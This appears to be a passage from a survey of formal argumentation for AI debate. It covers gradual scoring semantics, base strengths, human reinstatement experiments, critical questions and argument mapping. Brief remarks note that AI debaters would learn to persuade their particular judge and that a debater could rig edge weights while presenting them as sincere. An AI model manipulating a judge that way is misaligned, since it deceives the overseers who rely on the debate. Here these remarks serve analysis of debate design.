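On a graph with cycles there is no leaf to start from. The usual method sets every argument's score to its base strength, then applies the formula to all arguments repeatedly until the scores stop changing. Sometimes they never stop. For example, if we add the sonar survey F, which contradicts the diver's report C, the two arguments attack each other. If both have a base strength of 1, each attack under DF-QuAD cancels the other argument completely, so both scores drop to 0. Neither argument then has an effective attacker, so both scores return to 1, and they keep alternating between 0 and 1.

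With base strengths of 0.5, C and F settle at 1/3 each despite the same loop, and the survey lowers A from 0.281 to 0.25. Under grounded semantics, the survey moves A from accepted to undecided. The gradual score changes little because it was already low.

Mossakowski and Neuhaus prove that every well-behaved semantics of the two-step kind converges on graphs without cycles, and that none based on adding strengths can converge on all graphs. One remedy is to damp the formula so that attackers and supporters have less effect. Potyka shows that the known convergence guarantees of this kind reduce open-mindedness, which is how far attackers and supporters can move an argument's score. In the extreme case, a formula that ignores all attackers and supporters always converges.

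The other remedy is to move each score only a small part of the way at every step. In the limit this becomes a differential equation,

dσ(a)/dt = (the score the formula gives a now) − σ(a).

For the two reports with base strength 1, the scores fall from 1 to 0.5 and stay there. Potyka had no general proof that the continuous version converges but found no case where it failed. In 2025, Yin and colleagues wrote that it had still solved every known case. A plain debate tree doesn't need the continuous version, but a graph in which designers have merged repeated claims might.

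### Where the base strengths come from

The most serious objection to scoring arguments by degree is that someone has to choose the base strengths and the cut-off, and these choices can decide the result. In the bridge dispute, DF-QuAD gives A a strength of 0.437 if every argument starts at 0.7 and 0.564 if every argument starts at 0.8, so A crosses the 0.5 line even though the dispute hasn't changed. Under quadratic energy, A stays below 0.5 whenever all the arguments start at the same strength below 1.

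In *The Inverse Problem for Argumentation Gradual Semantics*, Oren, Yun and colleagues (2022) asked whether initial weights can be found that produce a desired ranking of the arguments, and gave an algorithm to search for them. Libman and colleagues then proved that, for a family of formulas that includes the h-categoriser, such weights exist for every ranking, whatever the attacks between the arguments.

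A decision can change without extreme numbers. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that feeds a patient and has to choose between a slow and a fast pace. With every base strength at 0.5, the quadratic energy scoring method gives 0.5 for slow and 0.505 for fast, so the robot feeds quickly. When the base strengths reflect a patient who cares most about safety and least about enjoyment, the scores become 0.54 for slow and 0.45 for fast, so the robot feeds slowly.

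A common default is to give every argument a starting score of 0.5. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, use this as a neutral starting point when the data contain no weights. That may be reasonable for ranking arguments within one graph, but it is not neutral for a yes-or-no verdict with a cutoff at 0.5, because a claim with only attackers starts at the cutoff and can only fall. Han and colleagues, who accept a claim at 0.5 or above, also try starting it at a language model's own estimate of the answer. This removes the arbitrary number but lets the model's initial estimate influence the verdict.

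Civit and colleagues propose having users rank arguments by preference instead of assigning numbers. Users may also mark some arguments as much more important than others, and a function turns the ranking into base strengths. People find ranking easier than picking decimals, but someone still has to choose the highest and lowest values and the size of the gaps. Ranking arguments by importance to a patient also doesn't measure how likely they are to be true. *ARGORA* (2026), a system that scores arguments from language models, excludes base strengths of 0 and 1 because values near those extremes can make the result insensitive to the attacks and supports.

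Yin and colleagues instead accept that the numbers are open to dispute and give people a way to dispute them. In their contestability problem, a user thinks a claim's score is wrong, and the task is to find edge weights that would produce the score the user wants. They first work out the range of attainable scores. The highest comes from setting every support to 1 and every attack to 0, and the lowest from the weights that hurt the claim most. For the formulas they study, every score in between is attainable on a graph without cycles.

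In the bridge dispute with base strengths of 0.5, DF-QuAD can give A any score from 0.125 to 0.5. A councillor who thinks A deserves 0.8 cannot raise it that far by arguing about relevance, and has to defend a higher base strength or find new evidence.

For a target score within the attainable range, Yin and colleagues calculate how much a small change in each weight would affect the claim's score, then adjust the weights step by step until the score is within 0.01 of the target. They tested this on artificial graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, aiming for the middle of the range, and reached the target every time, though a few graphs needed more than one attempt. No people took part, so the tests don't show whether users would understand the adjustments or agree on them.

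Someone could also use the same procedure to rig the score. This matters little when a user is correcting film recommendations, one of the paper's examples, but it is a serious problem in a debate, where Bob could choose weights that lower A's score and present them as his sincere view of what is relevant. A judge can still use the sensitivities without letting either debater change the weights. Suppose the judge confirms that the invoice is genuine and raises E to 1. A's score rises to 0.375 and is now most sensitive to the link from E to D, at 0.19 per unit of weight, compared with 0.125 for each link in the other branch. The judge should therefore ask next whether the invoice covers this particular report.

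## Whether people judge as the formal rules say

A semantics or scoring formula determines the verdict for an argument graph, but a human judge who reads the same arguments may reach a different one. AI debaters would learn to persuade the judge they have, so it matters how people depart from the formal rules. Since about 2010, researchers have tested whether people judge as the rules say, mostly using short invented texts.

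### An answered objection still does damage

Under Dung's semantics, an argument recovers fully once its attackers are defeated. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested whether people's confidence in an argument recovers in this way. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai and gave them six sets of three arguments. In one set, argument A is that the battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt. Argument B attacks A on the grounds that the battery was changed that day, so it works. Argument C attacks B on the grounds that the garage was closed, so nobody changed the battery.

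Participants rated A's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average rating was 5.9 when they had read only A, 4.0 after they read B, and 5.2 after they also read C. The reply therefore restored 1.2 of the 1.9 points that the objection had taken away.

Rahwan and colleagues suggest that one objection prompts people to think of others. Their data also allow a simpler explanation, that C did not fully defeat B. A separate group of 18 people rated B's conclusion 5.1 on its own and 4.1, roughly "as false as true", after reading C. Someone who still half believes B has no reason to return to full confidence in A.

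Gradual semantics allow for this. To compare them with the data, treat ratings from 1 to 7 as strengths from 0 to 1, with 5.9 as A's base strength and the second group's ratings as the strength of B. Converted back to the seven-point scale, the ratings for A are:

| | After B | After B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| h-categoriser | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| DF-QuAD | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Quadratic energy | 4.3 | 4.9 |

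The comparison is rough, partly because different people rated A and B. Still, all three formulas restore less confidence than the participants did, and only quadratic energy comes closer to 5.2 than predicting a full return to 5.9 would. The partial recovery is evidence for degrees of belief over plain acceptance, but not for these formulas in particular.

The partial recovery also appeared in a larger sample. For *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen recruited 130 people for each of three experiments, using the same six sets and two new ones. The 103 people who finished the first experiment gave A an average rating of 5.61 when it appeared alone and 5.21 after the objection and reply. In the second, participants saw all three arguments at once and gave A an average of 5.12, so the surprise of a late objection probably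 doesn't explain the lower rating. In the third, participants first read the general rules behind the arguments, such as that a closed garage cannot change a battery. They rated A higher at every stage, but the rating still fell between the first stage and the last.

These experiments can't exclude a less interesting explanation, which is that participants read the attacks as mutual. Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, showed the original texts to 27 students and 14 argumentation researchers. Only 17% of the students and 44% of the researchers read the supposedly one-way attacks as one-way. Most thought the two arguments attacked each other. If B and C attack each other, A is no longer in the grounded extension, and Dung's own theory would lead us to expect a middling rating for A.

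When the texts made it clearer which arguments attacked which, a large majority of 45 students accepted A and C and rejected B, as every standard semantics requires. But the students could only tick "accept", "reject" or "undecided", so their answers could not show a drop from 5.9 to 5.2.

Rahwan and colleagues conclude that software that argues with people may do better to avoid topics that could reveal an objection, even one it can answer. Bob has the opposite incentive because, as under the scoring formulas, raising an objection can help him even if Alice answers it.

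### When the replies contradict each other

In the dispute between the clerk and the mayor, two conflicting accounts each answer Bob's objection, so A is in every preferred extension but not in the grounded one. Rahwan and colleagues tested this pattern in a second study with 47 people, some of whom saw one reply to the objection and some two conflicting replies. In one text, the objection depends on Cody being a bird, and the replies are that Cody is a rabbit and that Cody is a cat. Confidence in A recovered about equally in both groups, and thinking one reply better than the other made no detectable difference. This supports sceptical preferred semantics over grounded semantics, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference.

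Cramer and Guillaume found a much sharper result in 2018. They gave 60 students texts with this pattern and had them answer alone, discuss the texts in groups, and then answer again alone. On the arguments where the two semantics disagree, the final answers matched preferred semantics 100% of the time for texts about science and 97.5% for texts about calculation tools. The match fell to 67.5% for texts about news reports, probably because participants doubted the news itself. (One claim was that Donald Trump had shot a lion.)

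The science text made this verdict easy because the two laboratories disagree about whether amylase is an active or an inactive enzyme, and A requires only that it is an enzyme. People apparently accept what two disagreeing sources have in common. They may be less willing to do so when the disagreement makes both sources look unreliable. The philosopher John Horty had reported that most people he asked were suspicious of such conclusions, although he had not run a formal survey.

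Another rule, CF2 semantics, is relevant to loops of three. Within a loop, it picks a largest possible set of arguments that do not attack each other, whether or not the set can defend itself. With the three witnesses who accuse one another of lying, it accepts each in turn, so any argument that all three attack is always rejected. In a test of this pattern with 25 students and a single text, CF2 matched 56% of the answers that distinguish the rules, and preferred and grounded semantics matched 12%. The remaining 32% matched neither prediction.

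The results changed when the graphs became harder. Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, asked 61 students to imagine an island where some inhabitants lie about buried treasure. Each attack was one islander calling another untrustworthy, which limited the role of outside knowledge. Students saw 12 graphs of three to eight arguments each, both drawn and described. CF2 semantics predicted 75.5% of the final answers and grounded semantics 75.0%, compared with 68.4% for preferred and 62.8% for semi-stable.

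Cramer and Guillaume think grounded semantics did so well here because many students ticked "undecided" whenever they saw a reason for doubt. Grounded semantics leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a student who always ticked that box would match it 80% of the time without following any attacks. The instructions may have encouraged that answer, since a worked example told students to mark two islanders who accuse each other as undecided.

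They set aside 12 students whose answers were often incoherent. Of the rest, 22 kept to grounded semantics wherever their answers were coherent and 27 did not. For those 27, CF2 predicted 79.8% of answers, preferred 73.7% and grounded 73.1%. Because this group was chosen for departing from grounded semantics, CF2's lead over preferred is more informative than its lead over grounded. CF2 did worse than the other semantics only on a graph with a loop of six. Cramer and van der Torre (2023), in *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments*, have since proposed a semantics intended for rational human judges.

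A single "undecided" label also hides differences that people recognise. *Enumerating Preferred Extensions*, by Toniolo, Norman and Oren, tested the idea that a conclusion is more believable the more preferred extensions contain it, and participants tended to agree. This result supports grading arguments by strength, even where the grades come from Dung's extensions.

### What readers add to the text

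*Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, by Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, tests whether people follow stated preferences between sources. Its 161 online participants each read one of eight short texts. In the basic version of the politics text, a politician says that a region would be poorer if it became independent, and a financial expert presents a document showing that it would not. The paper's formal system favours the expert. The extended version adds newer research that disputes the document, and the system then favours neither side. The other texts were about a weather forecast, a used car and a romantic relationship.

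| Subject | Sided with the favoured speaker (basic text) | Could not determine who was right (extended text) |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 50% | 63% |
| Politics | 63% | 68% |
| Used car | 68% | 52% |
| Romance | 69% | 16% |

Participants mostly followed the formal system, but the topic mattered. The basic weather and car texts have the same logical form, yet 45% of the weather readers could not decide, compared with 32% of the car readers. Most of the undecided weather readers gave reasons specific to weather, such as "All weather forecasts are notoriously inaccurate". In the extended romance text, 48% sided with the speaker who had been less trustworthy. This might reflect what people believe about relationships, but that text also restored the weaker position in a different way from the others. Each text had only about 20 readers, so all the differences between topics are imprecise.

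In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, Polberg and Hunter presented two dialogues in five stages and asked participants at each stage how far they agreed with the statements, why, and how the statements were related. Participants added support links that a graph of attacks and defences could not account for. Some were sure that two statements were connected but unsure whether one attacked or supported the other. Participants also used more levels of agreement than "in", "out" and "undecided", and new, correct information did not always change their minds.

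Polberg and Hunter call these findings indicative, since the study was exploratory. It still gives more direct evidence for including supports and degrees of belief than the reinstatement experiments do, because participants could draw their own links, whereas an experimenter who supplies only attacks cannot find out that readers wanted supports.

### Whether seeing the graph helps

People might follow the rules better if they could see the structure. *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022) tested this with 98 master's students in Belgrade. After a short tutorial, the students completed 16 tasks, rating each argument from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong). Of these students, 57 saw the text with a graph and 41 saw only the text. The table gives the average share of answers that fit each principle.

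| Principle | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated arguments do not change a ranking | 73% | 89% |
| Arguments in matching positions in one graph get equal ratings | 72% | 91% |
| Two graphs of the same shape get the same ranking | 25% | 64% |
| An unattacked argument beats any attacked one | 47% | 73% |
| An unattacked argument gets the top rating | 39% | 57% |

The graph helped students follow every principle, but following them isn't the same as judging well. The third principle requires people to treat a dispute about a painter's marriages and a dispute about a murder alike if the arrows match. The last requires them to rate a claim "very strong" just because nobody in the text disputes it. Students with a graph may have paid more attention to the arrows and less to whether the arguments were good.

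A much larger study by some of the same researchers also found that the graph made no significant difference to whether people followed reinstatement. In *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024) showed 1,048 people in Britain and the United States one set of three arguments each, with or without a graph. They counted an answer as following reinstatement if it rated A above B, and C at least as high as A. Only 10% to 17% of participants in each of the four groups did this. Participants had no tutorial and took 100 seconds on average, so the Belgrade result may depend on teaching people to read the arrows first.

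The texts probably explain some of the failure too. In the neutral version, A is "It's not going to rain today," B is an objection based on the clouds, and C is the reply that they are cumulus clouds, which do not produce rain. Without a graph, the average ratings out of 5 were 2.30 for A, 3.16 for B and 4.14 for C. A includes no reason, and C only removes a reason to expect rain. Some cumulus clouds do bring showers, so a well-informed reader could also doubt C. In the car battery example, A does include a reason.

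*Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2025) also reports that people have difficulty with simple reinstatement, and suggests that their idea of defence differs significantly from researchers'. It finds that both instruction and graphs affect how well people apply the principles.

### A mistaken judge or a mistaken rule

Some departures from the rules are probably mistakes. In the Belgrade study, Vesic and colleagues found that students who tended to think past a tempting first answer followed the principles more often, but only in the group with graphs. The readers who distrusted weather forecasts were not making this kind of mistake, because they knew something that the formal version of the text left out. A reader who rates an undisputed but doubtful claim 3 out of 4 also breaks a rule, as a sensible judge should.

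Whether the rule should change depends on its purpose. Rahwan and colleagues want experiments to help validate formal semantics. If a program has to predict or persuade people, a rule that gets their reactions wrong needs changing. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues treat the rules as standards for how people ought to argue. They point out that people are notoriously bad at reasoning about probability, yet nobody rejects probability theory for that reason. In their view, experiments can show that a standard is too unnatural for people to follow, but not whether it is correct.

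An AI debate could use a semantics to correct the judge's overall verdict. The judge would assess the individual claims and links, and a program would compute the verdict from those assessments. This would stop an answered objection from still affecting the verdict, but it would also lose the weather reader's knowledge unless the judge could add it to the graph. Designers could therefore ask a judge who disagrees with the computed verdict why. If the reason is a missing argument, they can add it and compute the verdict again.

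A judge is harder to advise if they can say only that A seems weaker since Bob brought up the builder. Rahwan and colleagues had thought participants might end up more confident than they started, because they had seen an objection fail. In a debate that follows one path, a judge has good reason to become more confident, since a capable Bob would have used his best objection. The participants in Dubai had no such reason, because no opponent had chosen the objections they read.

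## Argument schemes and critical questions as templates for rebuttal

Bob's remark about the builder may leave a judge vaguely distrustful of the engineer. A list of specific questions about expert testimony could turn that distrust into an objection Alice can answer. An argument scheme is a named pattern of defeasible reasoning with typical premises and a typical conclusion. Its critical questions are a standard list covering ways such an argument can fail. The usual reference is *Argumentation Schemes* (2008), in which Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno describe about sixty schemes. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, trace the idea back to the "topics" in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*.

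### The engineer as an expert witness

Argument from expert opinion has this form:

- Premise: X is an expert in a field that covers claim P.
- Premise: X asserts that P is true.
- Conclusion: P is presumably true.

In the bridge dispute, X is the engineer and P is the claim that the bridge is sound. The scheme has six critical questions.

| Question | In the bridge dispute | Who raised it? |
|---|---|---|
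| Expertise: how credible is X as an expert? | What are the engineer's qualifications? | Nobody |
| Field: is X an expert in the field that P belongs to? | Does the engineer know about flood damage to foundations, or only about steelwork? | Nobody |
| Opinion: what did X assert that implies P? | Did the report say "sound", or "sound for light traffic"? | Nobody |
| Trustworthiness: is X personally reliable as a source? | Did someone with a stake in the result pay the engineer? | Bob, with D |
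| Consistency: does P agree with what other experts assert? | What do other engineers think of the bridge? | Nobody |
| Backup evidence: does X's assertion rest on evidence? | What did the engineer inspect, and when? | Bob, in part, with B |

Nobody asked four of the six questions. The opinion question could easily matter most. If the report cleared the bridge for cars only, Alice could answer both B and D and the town would still be wrong to let lorries across. B doesn't fit the list well, because the report may rest on excellent evidence that the flood has since made out of date. None of the six questions is about time, so a judge has to interpret the last one as covering it.

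The list also covers only the step from the report to the conclusion that the bridge is sound. Argument A goes on to conclude that the town should reopen the bridge. That step is practical reasoning, since it treats reopening the bridge as a means to a goal the town has. Calvo Figueras and Agerri's templates for that scheme cover conflicting goals, alternative actions, side effects and whether the action is practically possible. Nobody in the dispute asked whether the town could open only one lane, or whether the approach road survived the flood.

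Alice can use the same method on Bob. Suppose he expands B into an argument from cause to effect, saying that floods this high generally wash away the riverbed around piers and that there has been such a flood, so the riverbed has gone. The critical questions for this scheme include how strong the generalisation is and whether other factors could have interfered in this case. Alice might use the second question to reply that these piers stand on bedrock.

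### From a question to a legal move

Asking "Is the engineer trustworthy?" makes no claim, so by itself it adds no attack to the graph. A debate format therefore needs a rule for what happens after a critical question is asked. The rule could require Alice to answer any such question or withdraw her argument, or it could require Bob to produce evidence that the answer is unfavourable before she has to respond. Walton came to think that the right rule depends on the question.

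| Question | What an unfavourable answer attacks | Is asking enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise, field | The first premise | Yes |
| Opinion | The second premise | Yes |
| Backup evidence | The inference | Yes |
| Trustworthiness | The inference | No, Bob needs evidence |
| Consistency | The conclusion, if other experts deny it | No, Bob needs evidence |

Alice brought in the engineer as an expert, so she should be able to produce the credentials and the report. But people normally presume professionals are honest, and anyone can easily insinuate otherwise.

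In a structured debate, Alice could therefore state her argument and name its scheme. Bob would then pick a critical question and, if the rules require it, supply evidence. Alice would reply with a new argument that has its own scheme, and Bob could question that argument in turn.

Carneades, a formal model that Thomas Gordon, Henry Prakken and Walton published in 2007, builds these rules into the argument by distinguishing three kinds of premise. Alice must support an ordinary premise unless Bob accepts it. An assumption holds until Bob questions it, and then she must support it too. An exception counts against her argument only once someone shows that it applies. In the expert-opinion scheme, backup evidence is an assumption, while the expert's untrustworthiness and disagreement among experts are exceptions.

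This changes the result when there is no invoice. In Dung's framework D would defeat A, but in Carneades D is an unproved exception, so A survives. That outcome is better if Bob made the payment up, but worse if the payment happened and only Alice has the accounts, because the rule then protects the side that is hiding the evidence. A judge could deal with this by requiring Alice to say who paid, which at least commits her to a claim that someone can check.

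Carneades also gives each statement its own proof standard. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *CAF-Gen*, list a scintilla of evidence, preponderance of the evidence and proof beyond reasonable doubt among them. A scintilla requires one acceptable argument in favour. Preponderance requires that

weight of the strongest argument for > weight of the strongest argument against.

If the engineer's report has a weight of 0.7 and the best surviving objection has a weight of 0.5, the claim that the bridge is sound meets this standard. It does not meet the "beyond reasonable doubt" standard, which also requires the opposing arguments to have very little weight. The town can require the higher standard for the claim about the bridge and the lower one for the claim about who paid the engineer. A Dung-style semantics, by contrast, applies one rule to the whole graph.

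### One slot for every objection

An older way of dividing arguments, from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958), uses the same six parts whatever the subject. Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, explain them with a proposal for protected bike lanes. For the engineer's argument they could be:

- Claim: the bridge is sound.
- Grounds: the engineer's report says so.
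- Warrant: engineers are usually right about bridges they have inspected.
- Backing: the record of past inspections.
- Qualifier: presumably.
- Rebuttal: unless something has damaged the bridge since, or the engineer had a reason to mislead.

Alice never states the warrant, yet B and D both attack it. Writing it down gives the judge a definite statement to assess. In Vink and colleagues' software, a rebuttal can target the claim, the grounds or the warrant, which correspond to the conclusion, premises and inference in structured argumentation. But Toulmin's model has a single slot for rebuttals and no guidance on how Bob should fill it, whereas the expert-opinion scheme has six critical questions he can use. The advantage of Toulmin's model is that its six parts still apply when an argument fits no scheme on the list.

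### How reliably people and models use schemes

The method works only if people can tell which scheme an argument uses, and the evidence on this is mixed. Calvo Figueras and Agerri started from 60 arguments in political and moral debates that earlier annotators had labelled with schemes. Their two annotators could not connect nine of the arguments to the assigned scheme. The two reached an agreement score of 0.88 when filling in the blanks in the templates, such as which event is the cause.

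In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026), two annotators sorted 183 online comments into three groups: sound arguments that use one of the schemes behind common fallacies, other arguments, and comments with no argument. Their kappa was 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Only three comments ended up in the first group, and agreement on that group was 0.50.

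Models can recognise an argument scheme without judging whether someone has used it well. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier to detect fallacies, then tested it on sound arguments that share a scheme with a fallacy, such as citing a real climatologist where the fallacy would cite a talk-show host. It flagged 58.9% of these as fallacious, compared with 16.6% of the sound comments in the original benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, flagged 37.6% of the scheme-sharing arguments and 24.1% of the benchmark comments. When the prompt asked only whether an argument was fallacious, not which fallacy it was, Claude flagged the benchmark comments more often, so asking for a label causes part of the problem. Bob should therefore have to pick a critical question for the judge to decide on the facts, rather than being able to win by saying "appeal to authority".

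Calvo Figueras and Agerri also compared the templates with questions generated by two 2023 language models, Llama 2 and Zephyr. The models generated 495 questions about 21 texts, and 137 of the questions were relevant and could weaken an argument. Some applied to several arguments, which made 207 valid pairings of a question with an argument, and only 52 of these matched a template. About 16% were requests for a definition, which none of the templates include. Only 3% of the models' valid questions were about the reliability of a source, compared with 11% of the template questions, and only 3% were about exceptions, compared with 18%. D is a question about a source, so it is the kind of question a template would help a debater remember to ask.

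The same researchers then built a larger test, described in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025), with 220 texts and nearly 5,000 questions. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled the questions useful, unhelpful or invalid, with moderate agreement (kappa 0.54). The best of 11 models produced useful questions about 57% of the time. When models labelled questions for usefulness without human-labelled examples for comparison, their kappa with people never exceeded 0.1.

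Thirteen teams used this benchmark in a 2025 competition at the ArgMining workshop, writing three questions for each of 34 texts. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner scored 67.6%, or 69 useful questions out of 102, and the better of the two baselines scored 52.9%. Three of the top four teams used argument schemes. Two other teams tried schemes but dropped them because the gains were too small. Schemes tended to make the questions more useful but less varied, so the winning team had GPT-4o write eight candidates, half of them tied to schemes, and then select three. One team had models debate which questions to keep, but this worked worse than asking a single model.

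Some of the errors would matter in a debate. When Hillary Clinton referred to a trade agreement without naming it, many systems made up a name for it. When a moderator challenged Donald Trump, many wrote questions that supported the moderator's point instead of testing it. All these models are well behind those of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current debater could do. The low agreement among human annotators is a more lasting problem, because it limits how precisely anyone can measure progress.

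### Systems that build the questions in

In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) used critical questions to cross-examine nine models. Each model gave verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas. A judge model identified the main scheme in each argument and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the case, and the original model answered them in its defence. Two judge models then scored each defence on whether its claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient. They agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed on any criterion. About 18% of defences failed, and two of the nine models accounted for two thirds of the failures.

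Outright self-contradiction was rare, at 2.1% of scored defences. The weaker defences mostly hedged claims the model had first made without qualification. The scoring cannot distinguish evasion from a justified concession, which is a problem for debate because an honest debater should sometimes concede a point. A good score also doesn't mean the verdict is right, since models could defend opposite verdicts equally well. The method is more useful for finding arguments that fail their own standard questions.

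Baba and Chudziak had one language-model agent convert 402 student essays into Carneades models and another review the results. The reviewer accepted 35% at the first attempt and 91% within five rounds. Unsuitable schemes made up 39% of the problems it reported, and wrong proof standards 9%. Both agents ran on the same language model, and there was no human answer key for schemes or proof standards, so the approval rate may overstate the quality of the conversions. If a debate assigned the burden of proof by scheme, choosing the wrong scheme could decide who wins.

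A debate system from May 2026 uses a fixed argument structure without relying on Walton's lists. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, give each agent a graph of definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims that leads up to a thesis, partly modelled on Toulmin. In every round, agents direct a limited number of challenges at particular nodes. The defender must refute, concede or defer each one. A separate adjudicator scores both sides on logic and ethics and rules for one of them, or leaves the challenge unresolved if the scores are close. The agents then revise their graphs and try to increase

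thesis strength = average claim strength × n / (n + 1),

where n is the number of claims. No claim may be stronger than the weakest item it depends on.

These formulas have some odd effects. One claim of strength 0.9 gives a thesis strength of 0.45, while nine claims of strength 0.6 give 0.54, so an agent can gain by adding mediocre claims that survive challenge. Alice also lowers the limit on a claim's strength if she adds a second, less reliable diver to the evidence for it, although two witnesses should be better than one.

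Giovannelli and Kent tested the system mainly on debates about whether free will exists, between an empiricist agent and one that believes in the supernatural. The empiricist did better when the adjudicator weighed logic alone or logic and ethics together, and the other agent did better when the adjudicator weighed only ethics. The format usefully makes the adjudicator's standards explicit, but it gives no reason to prefer one set of standards over another. The experiments also cannot show whether the debates led agents towards the truth, because there was no correct answer to compare against.

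### Overlaps, gaps and too many questions

A judge with a list of critical questions from outside the debate can ask who paid the engineer even if neither debater mentions it. The list also makes debates comparable, since a judge can check whether two experts faced the same questions. But it can't supply the facts, and Alice may simply answer that the engineer is honest.

Schemes overlap, so the critical questions depend on which scheme an argument is assigned. The engineer is an expert, but is also in a position to know, having inspected the bridge. In Calvo Figueras and Agerri's 2024 version of the schemes, none of the eight questions for expert opinion is about honesty, which is covered under "position to know" instead. A judge who used only the expert-opinion label would therefore have no prompt for D. The obvious remedy is to combine the questions from every scheme that fits. *R-Debater*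 (2025), a system for generating debate speeches, already allows several scheme labels for one utterance. Philosophers dispute how to divide arguments into schemes, but a debate needs only a division that leads people to good questions.

The lists are incomplete too, as B's awkward fit suggests, and Walton never meant them to be exhaustive. Debaters should therefore remain free to raise objections that match no template, much as the winning team in 2025 wrote half its questions without schemes. Answering every question on a list also doesn't prove an argument. *TRACE* (2026), a method for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, includes in its score the share of applicable critical questions that an argument answers. If Alice answered five of the six questions about the engineer but left out the one about a bribe, she would still get 83% on that measure.

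Combining lists and allowing free objections lets Bob ask even more questions, which he could use to exhaust the judge or make Alice look evasive. If every answer invites six more questions, three levels of questioning produce 6 + 36 + 216 = 258. Burden rules help because they require him to give evidence for some questions, but he can still ask the rest without any. Carneades's preponderance standard helps with objections that survive, because it compares only the strongest argument on each side, so ten trivial objections count no more than the best of them. But it also ignores cases where several partial objections together carry more weight than any one of them.

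A limit on the number of questions is simpler and forces Bob to choose. Alternatively, a model can filter the questions. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) gives the winning team's prompt, which tells a "very strict" judge to pick the three best questions and keep only one of any that repeat each other. Every team in the competition that filtered or ranked its questions reported better results. However, the criteria need to suit the task. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes an essay tutor that selects one question, prioritizing relevance and then whether the student can answer without outside research. The second criterion makes sense for a tutor, but in the bridge dispute it would count against D, because nobody can find out who paid the engineer without looking at the accounts.

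## Turning prose into a graph

Semantics, scoring formulas and critical questions all need a graph to work on, but debaters write paragraphs. Here is the bridge dispute as prose, without the county's invoice:

> The engineer's report says the bridge is sound, so we should reopen it. Some people object that the report is older than the flood and that the builder paid the engineer, but a diver has checked the piers since.

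Someone has to decide how many claims this passage contains, which of them work together, what it leaves unsaid and what each objection attacks. Sensible people could decide differently, and their decisions can change who wins.

### Choices that change the verdict

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes the argument-mapping conventions used in a Princeton seminar whose students improved at logical reasoning more than a comparison group did. Each claim is a sentence in its own box. A green bracket labelled "because" joins the claims that make up one reason, and a red bracket labelled "however" joins those that make up one objection. Claims share a bracket if each must be plausible for the other to count, and get separate brackets if each counts alone. A dashed border marks a premise that the argument needs but the text does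 not state.

The two objections in the passage appear in one sentence, so a mapper may be tempted to put them in one node. If the mapper keeps them separate, C (the diver's check) defeats B (the report's age), but nothing attacks D (the builder's payment), so A loses under any of Dung's rules. If a single node reads "the report is old and the builder paid for it", C attacks that node and A wins. Numerical scoring makes the difference smaller but doesn't remove it. With every base strength at 0.5, DF-QuAD gives A 0.188 when B and D are separate and 0.375 when they share a node. Sharing a node is a mistake here because the diver knows nothing about who paid.

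Splitting an argument too finely causes the opposite problem. B rests on two facts, the date of the report and the date of the flood. Neither is an objection by itself, so they belong under one bracket. Alice can then defeat B by refuting either fact. A mapper who draws them as independent objections makes her refute both. If each fact has an independent 50% chance of being true, the joint objection holds 25% of the time, whereas at least one of two independent objections would hold 75% of the time.

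Many annotated graphs don't record this distinction. *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (Stab and Gurevych, 2016) leaves it out because it is often ambiguous in real texts and theorists still dispute whether a model needs it. The paper also represents every essay as a tree, in which a premise can support only one claim. That suits student essays, but it wouldn't work well if one clerk vouched for both the diver's report and the invoice. The tree would have to drop one of the links or copy the premise, and either change would hide that both claims depend on the clerk's honesty.

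The engineer's argument also needs an unstated premise, such as "nothing has damaged the bridge since the inspection". Writing it in a dashed box gives B a definite target. But a mapper who writes "engineers are never wrong" instead lets Bob easily refute a claim Alice never made. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) discuss this risk of creating a straw man in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*. (An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion.) Logic alone can't identify the right premise, since adding "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion" makes any argument valid. Pastor and Oostdijk therefore ask annotators to identify the argument scheme behind the step, then fill in what the scheme requires until the conclusion follows.

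The effort is worthwhile because readers tend not to challenge unstated claims. Pastor and Oostdijk cite a study of Italian campaign slogans from 2006, in which voters mostly did not challenge contestable claims that the slogans implied. When pilot versions stated the same claims openly, people immediately resisted them.

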